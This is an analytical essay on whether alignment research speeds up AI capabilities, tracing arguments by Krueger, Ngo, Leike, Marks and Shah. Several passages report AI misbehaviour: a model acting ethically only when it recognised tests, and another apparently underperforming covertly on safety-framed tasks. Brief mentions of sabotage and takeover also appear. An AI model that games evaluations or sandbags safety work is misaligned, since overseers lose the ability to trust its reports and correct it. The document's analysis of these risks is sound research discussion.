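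Ngo objects that earlier work normally lets people do more later, and that AI progress compounds. He also complains that safety researchers have used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to limit progress. He calls this reasoning a "bottleneck of the gaps".

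This is a fair criticism of the habit, but RLHF is one of the better cases for the overhang argument. OpenAI brought out GPT-3's hidden abilities very cheaply, so discovering them late could have caused a sudden jump. But hidden ability keeps accumulating only if companies keep building larger models. ChatGPT gave them a reason to do that, so avoiding RLHF might have left less ability to discover.

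### Leike's automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Leike said the team would build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to work out how to align smarter systems.

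Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that RLHF would not scale, and that a model trained this way might learn to avoid only "the kind of mistakes humans would find". He argued for scalable oversight on the grounds that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If an AI assistant points out a bug in a program, a person can check that bug much more easily than they could find it. People can therefore train the assistant with ordinary RLHF and use it to supervise the model that writes the programs.

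This is one way to get the safe first assistant that Krueger said was missing. Filan worried that training might instead produce critiques that merely sound good, and that each later assistant would inherit the problem. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and described a way to look for it:

1. Introduce subtle flaws into some answers.
2. Train a model to distinguish the flawed answers from the originals.
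3. Ask the model to criticise the answers, and count how often it mentions the flaw.

If the model can detect 90% of the flaws but reports only 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The test doesn't need a human expert to supply the right answers, but someone still has to check that the altered answers are worse.

Leike also discussed whether an automated alignment researcher would speed up capabilities. He divided the work into ordinary machine-learning engineering, which he expected the industry to automate anyway, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve oversight. His team would focus on automating work on the alignment questions. He accepted that a system good enough for this could also do capabilities research, but noted that large training runs take months, during which alignment researchers could use the system. He added that it was unclear how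 many easy efficiency gains remained. He also argued that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was much smaller.

That last argument depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at ten to one. If it instead gives each field the equivalent of 10,000 extra researchers, the totals become almost even, at 11,000 and 10,100. Leike's argument requires something like the second case, and whether that happens would depend on how a company allocates its compute. If 20% of a very large automated workforce worked on alignment and the rest on capabilities, the ratio would approach four to one, which is better than ten to one but still puts most of the new labour into capabilities.

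Leike was more willing than Christiano to say that RLHF had commercial value. He told AXRP that it makes models "a lot more commercially valuable", and that this encourages companies to fund similar research. After ChatGPT's success, work on improving RLHF had moved from OpenAI's alignment team to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people. This supports Christiano's view that companies will do such work once it pays, but also Krueger's argument, because a method from alignment research had become a large product effort.

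Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that technical safety work in AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He did not estimate the size of either effect. One reason he gave for joining the government was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so society needed to get better at coordinating. Krueger also wanted more coordination, but Irving was more hopeful that technical solutions would be available given enough time.

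### The alignment tax

Supporters of RLHF often point out that it can have a negative alignment tax. Suppose a model completes 60% of customers' tasks before alignment training and 70% afterwards. The tax is minus ten percentage points, so even a company that cares nothing about safety has a reason to use the method. Under Krueger's argument about demand, the same improvement is also a problem, because it gives customers a reason to buy more AI.

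The calculation also leaves out the two costs Krueger had raised, *assurance* (establishing that a system is safe) and keeping people involved in decisions. Suppose the better performance earns a company \$10 million a year, but proper safety testing costs \$4 million and waiting for people to approve important actions costs \$20 million. The full tax is then \$14 million. A company that skips the testing and the human review can still truthfully report that its alignment training had a negative tax.

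Leike shared some of this concern. He told AXRP that he worried less about systems being insufficiently aligned than about nobody knowing how aligned they were. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week from a model that was probably safe, while a few experts kept asking for more time. Krueger described a very similar temptation later that year. Leike proposed getting very good at measuring alignment and having independent auditors check the results.

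He also thought an automated alignment researcher could be worth using despite a fairly high alignment tax, because it would not have to compete with other companies' products. It would only have to be more useful than hiring more people, which is slow. This argument applies to tools that a company uses internally to make AI safe, but not to the products it sells.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capabilities?

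In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for data on how far safety and capabilities overlap. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and they tested which safety benchmarks make this easy.

They began by giving each language model a single capabilities score. They collected results on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then

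$$\text{capabilities score of model } i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results. The scores ranged from below −7 for a very small Qwen model to almost 5 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark. They measured how closely each benchmark's ranking matched the score's ranking with the Spearman correlation, which ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. They reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

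| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions used in scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Questions used in scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
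| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench and both scalable oversight benchmarks look like ordinary capabilities tests. The results for flattery and bioweapons are more worrying, because more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities.

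This supports part of Krueger's complaint, since a company can raise its score on many "alignment" benchmarks just by training a bigger model. But it doesn't show that any particular alignment project advanced capabilities. The models differ in size, data and training compute, and a larger model may do better on both alignment and capabilities tests without any alignment research.

The paper's own example of *calibration*, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows the difference. The Brier score, a common measure of prediction error, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. It has two parts, one for miscalibration and one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Take a model that always says it is 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time:

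$$\underbrace{(0.7-0.9)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{0.7\times0.3}_{\text{limited accuracy}}=0.04+0.21=0.25$$

If researchers train the model to output 70% instead, its error falls to 0.21 while its accuracy stays the same. This improves only its calibration, even though benchmark scores closely track accuracy across different models.

The paper's harsher conclusion, that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving capabilities, has the same problem. Oversight experiments use questions like those in GPQA to measure how much a method helps a weaker supervisor get the truth from a stronger model. Models' unaided GPQA scores do rise with capability, but that correlation does not measure how much the method helps the supervisor.

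To test a method, researchers would need to train the same model with and without it, then compare both safety and capabilities. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can help, but think people too easily ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design, and recommend rechecking them as training methods change. Even a careful comparison would miss the effect that most worried Krueger and Habryka, in which a better product brings in money for the next model.

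## Automated research and the renewed dispute, 2025–2026

In 2023 Krueger said that the field would not solve alignment and that people would need some way to agree to hold back. In 2025 he founded Evitable to campaign for that. On its donation page, Evitable gives its core message as "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". Its first projects were to explain AI risks to the public, test which messages work and get its people into high-profile media. The organisation was self-funded at first, and private donors had tentatively committed \$40,000 by the time it appealed for funds on the website Manifund.

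Krueger announced the organisation in *AI is not inevitable*, where he argued that nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so it is unreasonable to stake everyone's lives on progress stalling. He didn't know whether his plan was the best, but he hadn't heard a better one, and he thought the barriers to it were "political, not technical". Krueger has also called for dismantling the supply chain for AI computing hardware. In an interview with the podcast For Humanity, he said the world had less than five years to change course.

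### The assurance problem

In 2026 Krueger published two essays about his field's vocabulary. In the first, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls a researcher telling him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He writes that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

The second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, explains the change. Most AI researchers had dismissed alignment until GPT-3 made it a practical problem. Alignment techniques turned the model into "a product you could use without any cleverness". Krueger still separates an AI's goals from its capabilities, although this description resembles the slogan attached to his name, that alignment research mostly advances capabilities. GPT-3 could already do the tasks, so on this account alignment research made AI more useful without making it more capable. If the work also sped up capabilities,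 it did so indirectly, by attracting customers and investment.

Krueger's main worry is about *assurance*, or how anyone can tell whether alignment has worked. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, which he compares to training a dog with treats. They then have to guess from the model's behaviour what it learned. He thinks assurance could be much harder than alignment itself. He says that when a company calls its model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

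*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a case in which interpretability research exposed a misleading test result. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the network's internal activity that went with this recognition. When they partly suppressed it, the rate rose to about 8%. Without this step, the company would have drawn a false conclusion from the tests.

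Tests can also mislead even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. A model that passes 1,000 independent tests closely resembling real use could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If it takes a million actions a day, that could mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

Krueger thinks the word "alignment" hides this problem and several others, making the situation look safer than it is. People call a model "aligned" when they should ask how aligned it is, and nobody knows how much is enough. They also use the same word for a translation app, which only has to translate when asked, and for an agent that acts on its own initiative, which needs values good enough for people to trust it with "the keys to the kingdom". Krueger expects such agents to replace today's more passive tools even if the agents aren't trustworthy, because waiting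 for a person's next command is slow.

Companies also plan to have AI build smarter AI, which may work so differently that current alignment methods fail on it. Even an AI that does what its owner intends could serve a company that puts profit ahead of people.

Loose usage can also make alignment look worse than it is. Krueger himself warns against calling a model misaligned when it simply doesn't know how to do a task.

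### Ngo's retrospective

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, which he has since left. In an August 2026 post, *What just happened?*, he argued that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. His evidence was that alignment researchers helped build the first chatbot assistants at all three leading companies.

His main charge is about trust. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable. He isn't sure that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't think he can reliably work out effects on that scale.

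In a comment, Ngo describes how the distinction between alignment and capabilities research blurred, using three types of work. Type 1 work is aimed directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 is supposed to lead to more type 1, and type 3 to more type 2. Ngo puts Christiano's early theories in type 1 and his work on RLHF at OpenAI in type 2. At the time, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was doing type 3 work by scaling up OpenAI's language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger ones. Type 3 work is the same as capabilities research except for the stated reason for doing it.

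Ngo thinks such chains make self-deception easy, because people can always imagine a world in which their work helped. Many also said that someone else would build these systems anyway, but that was most likely to be another group of alignment researchers using the same excuse. This is a serious problem for the replaceability argument, which works only if the other people's decisions don't depend on the same reasoning.

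He blames the wider community, including himself, for being too charitable and too afraid of criticising powerful people. While writing, he discovered that he had once downvoted a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

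Ngo compares arguments about differential progress to an investor who recognises a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. He proposes that researchers:

- choose as if they were deciding for many more people than themselves, since others will copy them or reason the same way;
- say publicly which beliefs a major decision depends on, and admit it when those beliefs turn out wrong or change;
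- be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

He would also treat appeals to hard-to-check alternative histories as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them had shown a lot of integrity.

He exempts work that tries to understand something, even if it may also affect capabilities. He praises Anthropic's early research on how networks compute their answers, Owain Evans's studies of surprising model behaviour, and *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are. He even likes research on *double descent*, in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise, and then fall again as the model grows, though he calls it much more relevant to capabilities. Krueger, by contrast, drew the line in 2023 according to how ambitious a system the research was meant to produce.

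Ngo's evidence is better on what people did than on why they did it. He had cited OpenAI's scaling laws paper as something Amodei was unwilling to hold back, but withdrew the claim after commenters said that the company had delayed the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics of AI companies, had praised OpenAI's work on summarising with human feedback, mainly for measuring how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet at the time.

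A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team agreed that Ngo had described many of the dynamics correctly, but didn't recognise their own reasoning in his account. They remembered arguing at the time that WebGPT's supposed benefit for honesty was obviously not a good argument for the project.

### Replies from inside the labs

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed defence. He said he follows much the same policy as Christiano and Leike did, so if their work made things worse, he should change his own. He also called it "basically inevitable" that alignment progress speeds up commercialisation, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. This concession matches Krueger's argument about demand.

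Marks objected that Ngo had taken it for granted that the benefits were close to zero. He wrote that today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain. They often reason in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are useful for some work that can't be checked automatically. He thought all of this could have gone much worse, and gave some of the credit to building AI from language models.

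Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of it down to luck. It's hard to settle this without knowing how models would behave if nobody had done the research. Another commenter argued that the people Ngo criticises already accept that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but claim that the benefits outweigh the harm. To show that they were wrong, Ngo would have to weigh the benefits against the harm. Ngo replied that he couldn't do this convincingly, so he had focused on how people reason.

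Marks also defended doing RLHF before more sophisticated methods, because without it researchers can't tell how much those methods add. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly before training and 80% after training with debate. If plain RLHF would have reached 79%, debate added only one of those ten percentage points, and the rest came from human feedback.

He defended work on products less strongly. He said researchers who don't care about safety can often do it instead, although safety researchers learn useful things from it. He also publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's results make models more valuable. He compared the situation to that of engineers who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that it will also make their army more effective. Ngo thought the comparison was exactly right and said such engineers would also struggle to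 publish.

One commenter raised a different objection, about timing. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that customers and politicians notice. The commenter argued that if safety researchers fix those faults early, the next model also arrives sooner, so there is no extra time to benefit from the solution. On this view, researchers would do better to spend the early years on problems that companies can't yet see. Someone replied that a fault may be obvious enough for a company to fix it but not for the world to pause until the fix works, in which case an early start could still matter.

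### Does safety work help on average?

Ngo had been in a similar dispute in late 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained why Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work on problems where it could measure progress on existing models, such as detecting when a model knows it is being tested. In a comment on the post, Ngo complained that large parts of the safety field were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment", though he didn't mainly mean Nanda's team.

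The main reply came from someone Ngo thanks as "Rohin", evidently Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah objected that many people simply think they can reduce risk substantially through incremental work, which he said is how the vast majority of progress happens. He accepted that such work could backfire, as even a donation to a good charity could. He put the chance that any given part of the field makes things worse at 10% or more, but he expected the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

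Suppose a research programme has a 90% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by 0.8 points, so Shah would support it. Ngo doubts that anyone knows those odds. He said he felt confused about whether RLHF, model evaluations and nearly all governance work were good, bad or neutral, even on average, and he would rather not rely on luck. Shah suspected that they disagreed partly about how to make decisions. If so, better data on past projects would narrow the disagreement but might not resolve it.

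### Automating alignment research

By 2026, the plan Leike had defended at OpenAI, to build an AI that does alignment research, was central to the dispute. Ngo thinks Anthropic has pushed hard towards it over the past year. Marks described a broad version in which each generation of AI must not take over and must help people make the next generation safe. To help, it must be good at the research and not sabotage it.

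Krueger had called this chain of reasoning somewhat circular in 2023. Ngo objects that people have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so a company can keep believing the plan works until it fails.

The case for automating safety research is that AI could do a lot of it in the short time before systems become dangerous. Models are already strong at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies train them intensively. They are weaker at conceptual work, such as deciding what an AI should be aligned to or whether a safety argument holds. Some safety researchers therefore want to improve those skills. They expect this to have little effect on general AI development, because training on one narrow kind of task often doesn't transfer far. For example, teaching a model Ainu, a critically endangered language of northern Japan, would let it debate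 ethics in Ainu without making it better at ethics.

Opponents answer that philosophy differs from Ainu because it takes good judgement, careful reasoning about messy questions and reliability without an answer key, which a model also needs to invent a new architecture or choose a promising experiment. Even if the skill stays narrow, the method for teaching it might apply more widely. Telling a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers and later inspired general training methods. Ngo suggests that if automated alignment research had existed a few years earlier, it could easily have invented *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a later contribution to the debate, lists automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes.

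A rough calculation shows what each side is counting. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away. Better conceptual skills would make alignment research 50% faster, but would also speed up AI development by 10%, so the time left falls to

$$24 \div 1.1 \approx 21.8 \text{ months.}$$

In that time, alignment researchers would do as much work as they otherwise would in $21.8 \times 1.5 \approx 32.7$ months, a gain of 36%. For them the trade is clearly good. But someone trying to pass a law in Congress loses over two months and may get no help from a model that is better at philosophy. The policy campaign Krueger now runs is this kind of work. The calculation also holds only if the extra research is sound, and a model that is good at philosophy might still be untrustworthy.

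In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

### Alignment tests and deployment

Krueger had argued that a moderately aligned system is useful enough to sell but not yet safe enough to trust, and that companies will deploy it anyway. He called this the "ditch of danger." One of Ngo's commenters made the first part of this argument more bluntly, writing that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it, and so loses the money to build the next one.

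In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If poor alignment kept the model off the market, better alignment would presumably have let OpenAI sell it. Krueger's argument depends on this link between alignment and deployment.

The same decision counts against the idea that companies will release whatever they can sell. But customers don't want a badly aligned model either, so the decision could reflect ordinary quality control rather than concern about catastrophe. It also doesn't show how a company would treat a dangerous model that passed its tests.

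METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, mainly because their capabilities were limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026).

If that is right, deploying these particular models wasn't reckless. But a risk that is low mainly because models have limited capabilities may not stay low as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Krueger is worried about that later period. METR assessed the danger the models posed, not customers' reasons for buying them, so its judgement doesn't settle whether alignment research had brought their deployment forward.
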